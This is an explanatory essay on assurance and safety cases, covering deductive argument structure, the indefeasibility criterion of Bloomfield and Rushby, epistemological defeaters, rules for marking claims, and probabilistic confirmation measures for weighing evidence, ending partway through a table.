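# Can the strength of a safety argument be measured? Indefeasibility and graded confidence in assurance cases

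## What a safety argument is and what measuring its strength would mean

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Operators of oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants write safety cases, as do makers of cars, military equipment and some medical devices. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the practice to the most capable AI models. Someone has to decide whether each system may go into service, and to do so they need to judge how strong the argument is. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to express that judgment as a number.

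Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s, which observed that detailed rules had not made workplaces safe. People complied without thinking, and lawmakers could not keep up with the technology. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks, choose their own precautions and explain why these were enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of an older code that might have required builders to drill rivet holes rather than punch them. Under the newer approach, the builder chooses the method and must justify the choice.

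Testing cannot replace the safety argument, at least for the most critical systems. Airliners must not suffer a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system without failure for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

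Developers write the case, ideally while they design the system. Assessors, who may be regulators, certification bodies, customers or independent auditors, then review the argument rather than rebuilding it. They look more closely at anything that worries them, then accept or refuse the case. The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), adds that the case should inform decisions throughout the system's life, including the decision to retire it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare the process to a trial, where fingerprints and witnesses are evidence but an attorney still has to explain to the jury why they support the verdict.

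### Claims, evidence and side-claims

A claim is a statement about the system. The top claim states the property at issue. Subclaims support each parent claim, and evidence such as test results or analyses supports the lowest subclaims.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases. Their paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) uses the claim "the software contains no unreachable code" as an example. Unreachable code is part of a program that should never run in operation, such as a debugging routine that the developers have disabled. Engineers count it as a hazard because a fault may set it running, with unpredictable consequences.

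To investigate the question, the developers can write tests from the requirements, run them, and record how thoroughly they exercise the program. If the tests exercise all of it, there is no unreachable code. Strictly, the test report establishes only a measurement, the coverage the tests achieved, and the developers need a further step to get from this to the useful claim about unreachable code. If the coverage falls a little short, they add static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code without running it. The two methods rest on different principles, so there is some hope that they will not both miss the same thing.

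| Part of the argument | In the example |
|---|---|
| Parent claim | The software contains no unreachable code |
| Subclaim, with test results as evidence | There is no unreachable code of the kinds that testing can expose |
| Subclaim, with the tool's output as evidence | There is no unreachable code of the kinds that static analysis can expose |
| Side-claim on the testing step | The team measured coverage on the machine code that will run, not on the source text |
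| Side-claim on the combination | Between them, the two methods expose every kind |

A side-claim states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the parent claim. It is easy to leave out because it concerns the reasoning rather than the machine, and it is often where the argument is weak. In the example, most engineers would find the two subclaims easier to defend than the side-claim in the last line of the table.

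### Deductive steps, validity and soundness

A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims and the side-claim are true. It is inductive if the subclaims make the parent claim more credible without guaranteeing it. (Mathematical induction is something else.) Goodenough and colleagues give a skeleton of the commonest safety argument: hazard A has been eliminated, hazard B has been eliminated, so the system is safe. As it stands the step is inductive, since there may be a hazard C. Add the side-claim that A and B are the only hazards, singly and in combination, and the step becomes deductive:

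(side-claim and subclaim A and subclaim B) → parent claim.

This moves the doubt about hazard C to the side-claim without making anyone safer, but a reviewer can now ask what method the team used to find hazards and how diligently they applied it. This is the main reason Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, want steps to be deductive wherever possible. They think an inductive step contains a doubt that nobody has named. Goodenough and colleagues instead hold that the premises of a good case give rational but revisable support, and that no list of possible exceptions is ever complete.

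An argument is valid if its steps fit together logically, regardless of what its claims mean. If the testing branch ends in a claim about the source text but the step above it needs a claim about the machine code, the argument is invalid, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about software. An argument is sound if it is valid, all its steps are deductive and its premises are true. If the case states that the team measured coverage on the machine code when they actually measured it on the source text, the argument is still valid but unsound. SCSC describes an intermediate state, common during development, in which the reasoning is in place but the evidence is not yet available, so the argument is valid but unsupported and therefore not yet sound.

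People can be wrong about whether a premise is true, so in practice a verdict of soundness is a judgement that the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that this judgement be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision, but the verdict is still yes or no.

### Failure, belief and justification

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a statement. These numbers must obey the rules of probability, so an assessor who puts 0.95 on "no unreachable code" must put 0.05 on its denial and at most 0.95 on any claim that implies it. The 0.95 describes the assessor's state of knowledge about this particular program, not the proportion of programs that have no unreachable code. In discussions of assurance cases, confidence usually means this kind of probability, and probabilistic doubt is one minus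 confidence.

People who ask how strong a safety case is may mean one of three things. They may mean how likely the system is to fail, for example per hour of flight or each time a reactor's shutdown system has to act. That likelihood depends on the system and its surroundings, and would be the same if nobody had written a case. They may mean confidence, or how likely the assessor thinks the claim is to be true. Or they may mean how well the argument justifies the claim, which is how much reason it gives the assessor to believe the claim beyond any they already had. Goodenough and colleagues asked in 2012 whether "confidence" meant likelihood of truth or degree of justification, and wrote that no adequate answer existed.

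When a claim specifies a failure rate, confidence in the claim is distinct from the failure rate itself. An assessor might be 70 percent sure that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The assessor must then be at least 70 percent sure that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, and might well be 95 percent sure. The higher confidence would come only from the weaker claim, since the system, the evidence and the true failure rate are the same. A confidence of 95 percent therefore means little unless the claim is also stated.

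Confidence in a claim is easily confused with the justification an argument provides for it. Suppose an assessor has seen a supplier deliver fifty programs without any unreachable code, and is 98 percent sure that the fifty-first is clean. The supplier submits a case whose only evidence is a test report, which turns out to describe a different product. If the assessor ignores what this mistake suggests about the supplier's care, they are still 98 percent sure, and the argument has added nothing. A second supplier is unknown to the assessor and its program is untidy, so the assessor starts at 30 percent, and a thorough static analysis raises the figure to 90. The first case still ends with the higher confidence, although only the second argument gave the assessor reason to be more confident. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that a high probability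 for a claim, given the evidence, may only reflect a high probability beforehand. They therefore look at how much the evidence changes the probability, using formulas known as confirmation measures.

The fifty clean programs are also evidence and belong in the case. But somebody has to write them in and show that the fifty-first program resembles the others in the ways that matter (the same team, the same compiler), and a reviewer can dispute the resemblance. A good reason that nobody wrote down doesn't help the regulator, who has to defend the approval, or the engineers who modify the system ten years later.

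A long safety argument can also fail to reflect the actual machine. Rushby recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, found that safety cases were often compliance exercises that produced only "paper safety".

### Ranking and measuring

A number attached to an argument measures its strength only if the number has a fixed meaning, so that two readers of "0.9" understand the same thing by it. Words often lack a fixed meaning. The statistician David Spiegelhalter notes that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and that this contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite this episode, also discuss the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious worries about the space shuttle's rubber seals in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were precise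 but lacked grounds and understated how little anyone knew.

A better-supported claim must also get a higher number, and competent assessors who work separately from the same case should arrive at roughly the same result. Alan Wassyng and colleagues, whom Goodenough and colleagues quote, regard an "objective, repeatable assessment" of confidence as the key ingredient missing from safety cases. A method needs these basic properties before it is worth testing further with real assessors, and it would have to pass those tests to be fit for use in certification.

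A ranking gives less information than a scale because it does not show how far apart the items are. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains the difference using the work of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who graded scientific hypotheses by how far they get through a series of increasingly demanding tests. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has better support than a rival that fails it. Cohen insisted that these grades only rank hypotheses, which rules out adding or multiplying them. Intermediate grades also cannot be compared across fields, because the tests differ.

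The restriction matters in practice because reviewers like to mark the parts of a case low, medium or high. Suppose one argument has two subclaims marked medium, and another has one marked low and one marked high. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both arguments average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 10, the first argument averages 2 and the second 5.5. With 0, 9 and 10, the first averages 9 and the second 5. All three codings preserve the order of the marks, so which argument has the higher average depends only on the choice of coding.

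Subjective probability is meant to do more than rank claims by confidence. If a false claim would cost a fixed sum, then cutting the doubt from 10 percent to 5 percent halves the expected loss, so we can ask what that reduction is worth. Philosophers still argue about how much of this numerical structure corresponds to anything in a person's beliefs. Even if all of it does, the scale measures confidence, and it does not follow that there is also a scale for justification.

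### Why graded standards create a demand for degrees

Regulators do not ask for the same effort everywhere. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe; Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Each level carries a number of objectives for the developers to meet, some of them "with independence", which means that somebody other than the author does the checking. Rushby gives the counts for the four upper levels:

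| Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

IEC 61508, the standard for programmable electronic systems in industry, has safety integrity levels from 4 (the most demanding) down to 1. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from D down to A.

This economy is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with soundness. If the Level A argument is sound and needs all its premises, how can an argument with fewer of them also be sound? Rushby distinguishes several ways of weakening a case. Developers might drop a subclaim, which breaks the deductive step above it, and he advises against this. They might keep every claim but accept less evidence for some. Or they might restructure the argument, as between Levels C and D, where the low-level requirements disappear and developers have to justify one long step from the high-level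 requirements to the code.

Accepting less evidence is the situation that matters most here. If the developers in the unreachable-code example settle for a less demanding measure of test coverage, the argument may well remain sound, but anyone would be less confident in its conclusion. The yes-or-no verdict is the same for the cheaper case and the more expensive one, so it cannot show what the extra money bought. A ranking would be enough to confirm that the more expensive case is stronger. But a manager or regulator would want to know how much stronger it is to judge whether the difference is worth the price, and this is the strongest reason for wanting a measure.

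The standards have worked without one. Rushby noted in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements, although some incidents had resulted from faulty requirements.

Graydon and Holloway, who examined twelve proposed ways of calculating confidence, hold that such figures should not be used to help decide whether a critical system enters service until someone has shown that the figures can be trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a calculation can usefully compare arguments and guide effort, provided people have first judged the arguments sound and dealt with the objections to them. They disagree about whether the number then adds anything to that judgement or only makes it look precise.

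## Indefeasibility as a yes-or-no standard

If people must judge an argument before anyone calculates with it, they need a standard. Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be sound and indefeasible. They took the word "indefeasible" from epistemology, the study of knowledge, where philosophers had used it to repair a failed definition.

### Gettier's problem

From Plato onward, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. In a 1948 book, Bertrand Russell described a case that does not fit this definition. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, and she has a reason for her belief, since people tell the time by looking at clocks. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The same glance ten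 minutes later would have misled her, so few would say that she knows what time it is.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two more cases of this sort in a three-page paper that has since been cited more than 3,000 times. In one, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a man has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so the conclusion is true. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, finds that in all these examples, bad luck that could easily have made the belief false is followed by good luck that makes it true anyway.

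Engineers can be lucky in the same way. Suppose the team in the unreachable-code example measures test coverage on the source text instead of the machine code, and the program happens to contain no unreachable code. The claim is true and a test report appears to support it, but the same method could lead the team to a false conclusion about the next program.

One early remedy was to require that knowledge not depend on any false belief. Alvin Goldman's fake-barn example shows why this is not enough. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns, happens to look at one of the few real ones, and believes it is a barn. He did not infer this from anything false, but he was right only by luck.

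### Knowledge without defeaters

In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge is *undefeated* justified true belief, except for any basic knowledge that rests on no other statement. Peter Klein proposed a similar definition in 1971. The shared idea is that a person knows something only if there is no true statement that would remove their justification if they came to believe it. Such a statement is called a defeater. Alice's defeater is "the clock has stopped", and Henry's is "nearly everything here that looks like a barn is a fake". Neither of them has heard it, so both still have good reason for what they believe, but they lack knowledge because the defeater exists.

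In this simple form, the definition excludes too much. In Lehrer and Paxson's example, a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was elsewhere and that his twin brother was in the library, but she is a pathological liar and there is no twin. Still, it is true that she said it, and a witness who learned only that would have to doubt what they saw. The definition therefore implies that the professor doesn't know Tom stole the book, even though the professor never heard the lie.

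*Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (Hauptli, 2013) traces how Lehrer and Paxson repaired their definition. They first added that a defeater must be something the person has full justification for thinking false. The professor has no view on what Mrs. Grabit said, so her statement no longer counts as a defeater. Alice does have reason to think that the clock is running, so "the clock has stopped" still counts. But someone could join Mrs. Grabit's statement to an unrelated truth that the professor has good reason to disbelieve, perhaps about the professor's own birthplace, and the combination would count as a defeater. The final definition closes this loophole by applying the same test to every consequence of the combined statement that would itself undermine the justification.

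Other philosophers set different limits on what counts as a defeater. Klein later excluded defeaters that depend on a falsehood, such as the claim that the twin exists. Marshall Swain, John Pollock and others counted a defeater only if it still holds once all further truths are taken into account. On their view, the fact that Mrs. Grabit is lying defeats her testimony and restores the professor's knowledge.

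### A standard for justification

Rushby departs from the philosophers here because their definitions of knowledge require truth, and an assessor cannot look up whether a safety claim is true. In his slides *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, he writes that truth requires omniscience, "so this is a criterion for justification, not knowledge". He keeps the idea of a defeater and uses it to decide when a belief has enough justification, which is when there is no new information that would change the assessment or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any".

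That qualification changes the standard considerably. In the philosophers' definition, a defeater is a fact that undermines Alice's knowledge whether or not anyone could have discovered it. Rushby's test covers only the defeaters that competent people can think of after a hard search. People can meet that standard, but they can still be wrong when they do.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's later, fuller account of the search, people must have considered and countered every credible objection so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a manifesto for their method, allows doubts to remain if people have identified, examined and consciously accepted them. A case falls short if there may be doubts nobody knows about, or if people know of a doubt and have not dealt with it. Developers can stop working on the case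 once it meets this condition.

Alice would fail this test, since an assessor would ask how she knew the clock was running. She could have checked by watching the hands for a minute or finding a second clock.

### Assessing a case step by step

The assessment first establishes that the case is valid in form. A software tool called Clarissa/ASCE draws the case as a diagram and checks that everything connects to a single top claim and that each branch ends in something permitted there, such as evidence or a declared assumption.

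Every reasoning step must also be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach natural language deductivism, which treats an argument in ordinary language as an informal counterpart of a proof. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, because she thought everyday arguments do not work like this. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", since they are not trying to describe everyday arguments. Their premises are plausible rather than certain, as they would be in mathematics, so the conclusion is only plausible too. The logic stays very simple. If engineers need a difficult proof, for example that a program satisfies its specification, they do it separately and include the result in the case as evidence.

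Developers build the argument from five kinds of step. They can make a claim more precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate a value, or bring in evidence. Side-claims state the conditions under which a step is valid. Rushby gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds. Its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, or 9 in total. The claim follows only if the mechanism that connects them adds no more than 1 millisecond, and a side-claim has to state this. Some ways of splitting a claim fail altogether. For example, an airplane may be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are all safe.

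People then read the written justification for each step. For a reasoning step, they ask whether the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are. For a step that brings in evidence, they ask whether the evidence is strong enough for them to accept the claim as a premise. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain that the tool has no checkbox for approving a step. It treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, because a defeater also records what is wrong. As a result, a step three experts have approved looks the same as a step nobody has read, so assessors need a separate record that someone has read each step.

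Developers and reviewers also search for defeaters to counter confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. This bias is the main worry about assurance cases. A reviewer may start with only a suspicion, which someone must later either dismiss or turn into a specific claim and investigate in a small argument of its own. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developers revise the case and perhaps the system. If it refutes the defeater, they can keep the exchange on file so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

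Reviewers can use Pollock's classification of defeaters to look for objections. They can argue that a claim is false (for example, because some routine never runs), that it does not follow (because neither method exposes a certain kind of unreachable code), or that its support is bad (because a report describes another product). Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, did not find the classification very helpful, but three years later he suggested it as a guide for reviewers.

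### Marking claims true, false or unsupported

Once a case contains defeaters, readers need to see which parts of it are still open. Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for marking each claim true, false or unsupported, from the bottom up. The marks describe the state of the argument, so "true" means that the claim is supported and no challenge to it stands.

| What the claim has beneath it or attached to it | Mark |
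|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Unsupported |
| Nothing, but the developers have declared and justified it as an assumption | True |
| Evidence, where the claim reports what the team measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| A measurement, where the claim states what the measurement means | True if the measurement strongly supports it, false if it strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
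| Subclaims and a side-claim | True if all of them are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A defeater, whatever else supports the claim | Unsupported, unless the defeater is marked false |

In the unreachable-code example, suppose a reviewer suspects that the tests ran on an older version of the program than the one the team will deliver. The reviewer attaches this suspicion to the testing step, and the team consults its version records. The marks change as follows:

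| Situation | Defeater | Testing subclaim | Static-analysis subclaim | Parent claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | None | True | True | True |
| The reviewer raises the suspicion | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |
| The records show that the versions match | False | True | True | True |
| The records show that the versions differ | True | Unsupported | True | Unsupported |

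A suspicion affects the parent claim as much as a confirmed flaw does. The developers look at the defeater's own mark to decide what to do next. If the defeater is marked unsupported, they have to investigate it; if it is marked true, they have to test the right version.

Finding that the versions differ does not make the testing subclaim false, because tests on an old version don't show that the new one contains unreachable code.

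For similar reasons, a false subclaim or side-claim makes the parent claim unsupported, not false. The step states that the parent claim is true *if* the subclaim and the side-claim are true, which implies nothing about the parent claim when one of them is false. To conclude that the parent claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, like concluding that the grass is dry because it did not rain, when someone may have run a sprinkler. Suppose the side-claim "the team measured coverage on the machine code" is false. The program may still be free of unreachable code even though the team measured the wrong thing.

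Sometimes a false subclaim shows that the parent claim is also false. If static analysis finds a disabled routine, the software contains unreachable code and the parent claim is false. The rule still marks the parent claim unsupported rather than false, because the tool does not interpret what the claims mean. To record that a claim is false, developers can attach an exact defeater, which states the claim's negation. If the exact defeater is true, the claim is marked false. Exact defeaters also make it possible to argue for safety by eliminating the reasons for doubting it.

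### Why the standard has no degrees

Under these rules, one unanswered defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, however strong the rest of the case is. In a case with 200 claims, all of them necessary, the top claim gets the same mark whether one defeater is unanswered or fifty are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that soundness "lacks graduation".

They accept this because they distinguish weak evidence from missing evidence. Evidence is weak if, for example, the team has run too few tests. Developers can improve it gradually by running more tests, spending more hours on review, or adding a different method. Evidence is missing if nobody has dealt with some concern. If the team tested the wrong program, more tests of that program will not help. In his talk *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby says that developers can use probabilities to measure and manage weak evidence, but that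 a missing piece causes confidence "to collapse", so he wants them to eliminate any gaps.

The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Another of Rushby's examples of a gap is a faulty test oracle. An oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether a test has passed. If it could be faulty, he writes, the tests "have no evidential value". But illustrative figures in the talk imply that a bad oracle removes most of the tests' value, not all of it. With a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and an incorrect one passes 5 percent of the time, so a pass is 20 times as likely from a correct system. With a bad oracle, the figures are 50 and 30 percent, so a pass is still about 1.7 times as likely from a correct system. Anyone who could estimate how likely the oracle is to be bad could also estimate how much value the tests lose.

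People can therefore grade only the gaps they have noticed, though Rushby would rather they closed them.

### The case against steps that only suggest their conclusion

Rushby also objects to inductive steps because each one presumably lacks a premise that would make it deductive. If nobody can imagine what that premise is, the step is a fallacy. If the developers know something about it, leaving it out is irresponsible. If they know nothing about it, they cannot tell how much doubt it represents, so any estimate of the step's strength is groundless.

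Rushby also has a practical argument. Assurance cases are usually too large to take in as a whole, so reviewers have to check them piece by piece. They can do this with deductive steps, provided they also check that each claim means the same thing where the developers establish it and where they use it. If a step has an acknowledged gap, either the gap is insignificant and the developers could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the case deals with it and the reviewer has to find it. Rushby blames inductive steps for padding too, because they give developers no criterion for having done enough. He cites Hawkins and colleagues, who noticed developers adding claims "just in case" until the arguments became "voluminous" and "rambling".

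The practical argument is the better of the two. Anyone can make a step deductive by adding the premise "if these subclaims are true, then so is the parent claim". This works for bad arguments as well as good ones, so the fact that a step can be made deductive is little evidence of its quality. Adding a premise is only useful if people can investigate it, as they can with "these are all the hazards".

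Developers may also know how often a type of argument fails without knowing why. If 3 of the last 100 programs to pass a review later turned out to contain unreachable code, developers can roughly estimate how much to doubt the argument, but they don't know which premise is missing. Rushby could count this record as evidence, since he accepts expert opinion and incomplete testing when there are grounds for trusting them. But the record would support the claim only to a degree, and developers would still have to decide whether that was enough.

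The standard is less strict in practice than in principle. The manifesto calls for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". While a case is unfinished, developers can fill a gap with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". This side-claim has no evidence, so it stays unsupported and serves as a reminder of the gap.

### False alarms and unknown objections

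Misleading evidence like Mrs. Grabit's also arises in engineering. A static-analysis tool may report an error that is not there, or a reviewer may have heard something alarming about the compiler. Under the marking rules, any such doubt that a reviewer attaches to a necessary claim reopens the whole case until someone answers it. Reviewers might overwhelm a project with far-fetched objections, and developers might pad the argument to forestall them.

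Rushby replies that a nearly finished case already contains the answers to most objections, so people can dismiss the far-fetched ones quickly. Before that stage, he expects managers to screen objections for relevance. This is convincing late in a project but less so at the start, when the answers do not exist yet and someone has to pay to develop them. Still, a false alarm usually only delays a safe system, which is less serious than accepting an unsafe one.

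It is harder to see how anyone could rule out objections that nobody has thought of. Rushby answers that developers can search for them systematically and offer the quality of the search as evidence. For hazards, that evidence includes how well their search method has worked in the past.

Philosophers of science call a similar difficulty the problem of provisos. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something unyielding encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. Carl Hempel thought this raised a problem for how we understand and test scientific theories, though other philosophers disagree. Rushby treats a forgotten proviso like a forgotten hazard. He concedes that nobody can be sure of having found them all, but argues that an explicit commitment makes people work harder. Developers who claim that their list is complete are saying,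 in his words, "this is where we make our stand", which gives reviewers more to attack than a statement that "there may be others".

This is a good reason to write the side-claim down, but not to believe it. Only the method's past record shows how often a diligent search still misses something. Someone would have to decide how low that frequency must be.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Rushby cites Chechik and colleagues, and Cassano and colleagues, as holding that assurance arguments cannot be deductive because systems are too complex and uncertain. He rejects this "emphatically" because, in his view, the whole point of an assurance case is to manage complexity and uncertainty.

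The earlier argument from hazards A and B shows what each side gets right. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that A and B are the only hazards. Once the developers state as a side-claim that there are no others, the step is deductive and reviewers have something specific to examine, so Rushby can insist that the move is not a trick. But the assessor is still only 90 percent sure that the side-claim is true.

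Rushby concedes in his 2017 paper that, strictly speaking, all assurance cases are inductive because nobody is omniscient. His method collects the doubt in the steps that rest on evidence. People accept those steps when the evidence crosses a threshold, so the yes-or-no verdict on the whole case depends on judgements of degree about the evidence. A case counts as sound whether its evidence crosses each threshold barely or easily. Small doubts can also add up over many premises, and the verdict does not show this.

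Being sure that no objections remain is also a matter of degree. Lehrer and Paxson faced a similar problem because they required "complete" justification. Ralph Baergen, whom Hauptli quotes, objects that justification comes in degrees. If "complete" means the highest possible degree, people hardly ever have it, and if it means a lower degree, someone has to specify how much lower.

Indefeasibility has the same difficulty. One team might look for defeaters for a week and another for a year, with outside reviewers, and both might honestly report that they cannot imagine any more. The team that spent a year has better grounds for saying so. Rushby accepts that some searches are more rigorous than others but sees no way to measure the difference. He recommends justifying each step "as rigorously as feasible", which gives an assessor little help in deciding between the two teams.

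None of this makes the standard incoherent, since juries also return yes-or-no verdicts on evidence that can be stronger or weaker. But it is reasonable to ask how likely a verdict is to be right. Rushby asks this himself and suggests treating a probability as a measure of confidence that the case is sound.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the developers have dealt with them. Aviation achieves this partly by restricting what engineers may build. A single adaptive controller could adjust an airliner's control surfaces from takeoff in warm, dense air to cruising in cold, thin air, but engineers consider such controllers too unpredictable. They instead use as many as 30 separate control laws, certify each one, and add complex rules for moving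 smoothly between them.

A self-driving car is not as predictable. Its vision system may have learned from data in a way that makes its inner workings opaque, and there is no good model of how other road users behave. In his talk, Rushby sees two unattractive options. Developers could keep indefeasibility as the standard but drastically lower the thresholds for evidence, or abandon indefeasibility and learn from crashes.

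He looks to monitors and backups for a solution. A simple monitor checks whether the complex system is staying within safe limits, and a cruder backup takes over when it is not. Engineers can understand both, so the safety argument can rest on them and rely very little on the learned component. This works only if the backup has something safe to do. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. They misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the ocean.

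Rushby would still keep indefeasibility, because it requires people to try to think of everything. That is a good reason to aim for indefeasibility while designing a learned system, but it does not show that the finished safety case could meet the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby present their account of confidence mainly for traditional systems, such as flight control and nuclear power generation, and address machine learning in separate work.

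## Weighing a single piece of evidence

Once every reasoning step is deductive, most of the remaining doubt lies in the steps that rest on evidence, and even Bloomfield and Rushby accept degrees of confidence there. Logic relates claims to other claims, but evidence consists of observations and measurements, so no rule of logic settles how many tests justify believing that a program contains no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a question about justified belief and answer it with probabilities or rough verbal equivalents.

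### From a measurement to a useful claim

In the unreachable-code example, the measured claim is that the tests achieved the specified coverage. This claim only describes the evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat it as certain once the test report is available. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the developers need a theory of testing that explains why unreachable code would show up as a gap in coverage.

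Evidence can support the measured claim without supporting the useful one. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. These figures support the measured claim that the fuselage was the most heavily damaged of the three on returning planes. They don't support the useful claim that the fuselage needs the armor, because every plane in the sample had survived. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and still return, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armor where there were no holes. When developers write the two claims separately, a reviewer can see that one is about damage and the other is about survival.

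### Probability and support

The prior probability of a claim C, written P(C), is the probability an assessor gives it before considering the evidence E. The posterior probability, P(C | E), is the probability they give it afterwards. The posterior may be high only because the prior was high, as with the trusted supplier whose test report described the wrong product.

Evidence can also strongly support a claim that remains improbable. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the 10 with the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 9 percent chance of having the disease. The result has made the disease about nine times as probable, but the person is still probably healthy. Bloomfield and Rushby report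 that people put the chance at 85 percent on average, and suggest that this estimate reflects how strongly the result supports the diagnosis.

An assessor needs both a confirmation measure and a posterior probability. Bloomfield and Rushby use the confirmation measure to judge whether the evidence is good enough, then take the posterior as their confidence in the claim.

### Three confirmation measures

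Confirmation measures have been part of Assurance 2.0 since Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed one in 1921. The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed another while breaking codes in the Second World War. The simplest is the posterior minus the prior. In the formulas below, "not C" means the claim is false, and logarithms are to base 10.

| Measure | Formula | What the assessor estimates |
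|---|---|---|
| Difference | P(C \| E) − P(C) | How probable the claim is with and without the evidence |
| Keynes | log [P(C \| E) / P(C)] | The same two probabilities |
| Good | log [P(E \| C) / P(E \| not C)] | How probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and if it is false |

All three are positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when it counts against the claim, and zero when it is irrelevant.

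Keynes's measure has a second form, log [P(E | C) / P(E)], which must give the same result, so assessors can use it to check their estimates. Suppose an assessor says that a report raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, but also that the probability of such a report is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 overall, a ratio of 1.5. Because the two ratios should be equal, the assessor needs to reconsider at least one of the four estimates.

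To use Good's measure, the assessor has to imagine that the program contains unreachable code and ask how likely the tests would be to achieve the same coverage anyway. The good test oracle discussed earlier made a pass 20 times as likely from a correct system as from an incorrect one, so it scores 1.3. The bad oracle made a pass 1.7 times as likely and scores 0.22. Good's measure also equals the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior odds, so a score of 1 always means the evidence multiplied the odds by ten.

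Good showed that skipping the contrary case can be misleading. Suppose we are in one of two worlds and want to know whether all our ravens are black. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so it counts *against* the claim that all our ravens are black, with a score of −1.

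### Two cases in opposite orders

Suppose one piece of evidence raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.9. The difference is 0.4, and Keynes's measure gives log (0.9 / 0.5) = log 1.8, or 0.26. A second piece of evidence raises a different claim from 0.01 to 0.1. The difference is 0.09, and Keynes's measure gives log 10, or 1.0. The first piece of evidence is more than four times as strong as the second by the difference measure, but only about a quarter as strong by Keynes's measure.

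Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could answer in words, which the assessor converts to numbers: 0.01 if they would be "very surprised" to find the claim true, 0.1 for "surprised", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.9 for "confident" and 0.99 for "very confident". Each of the two cases is one step up this scale, so neither is unusual.

| Change of opinion | Difference | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
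| Very surprised to surprised (0.01 to 0.1) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Surprised to neutral (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
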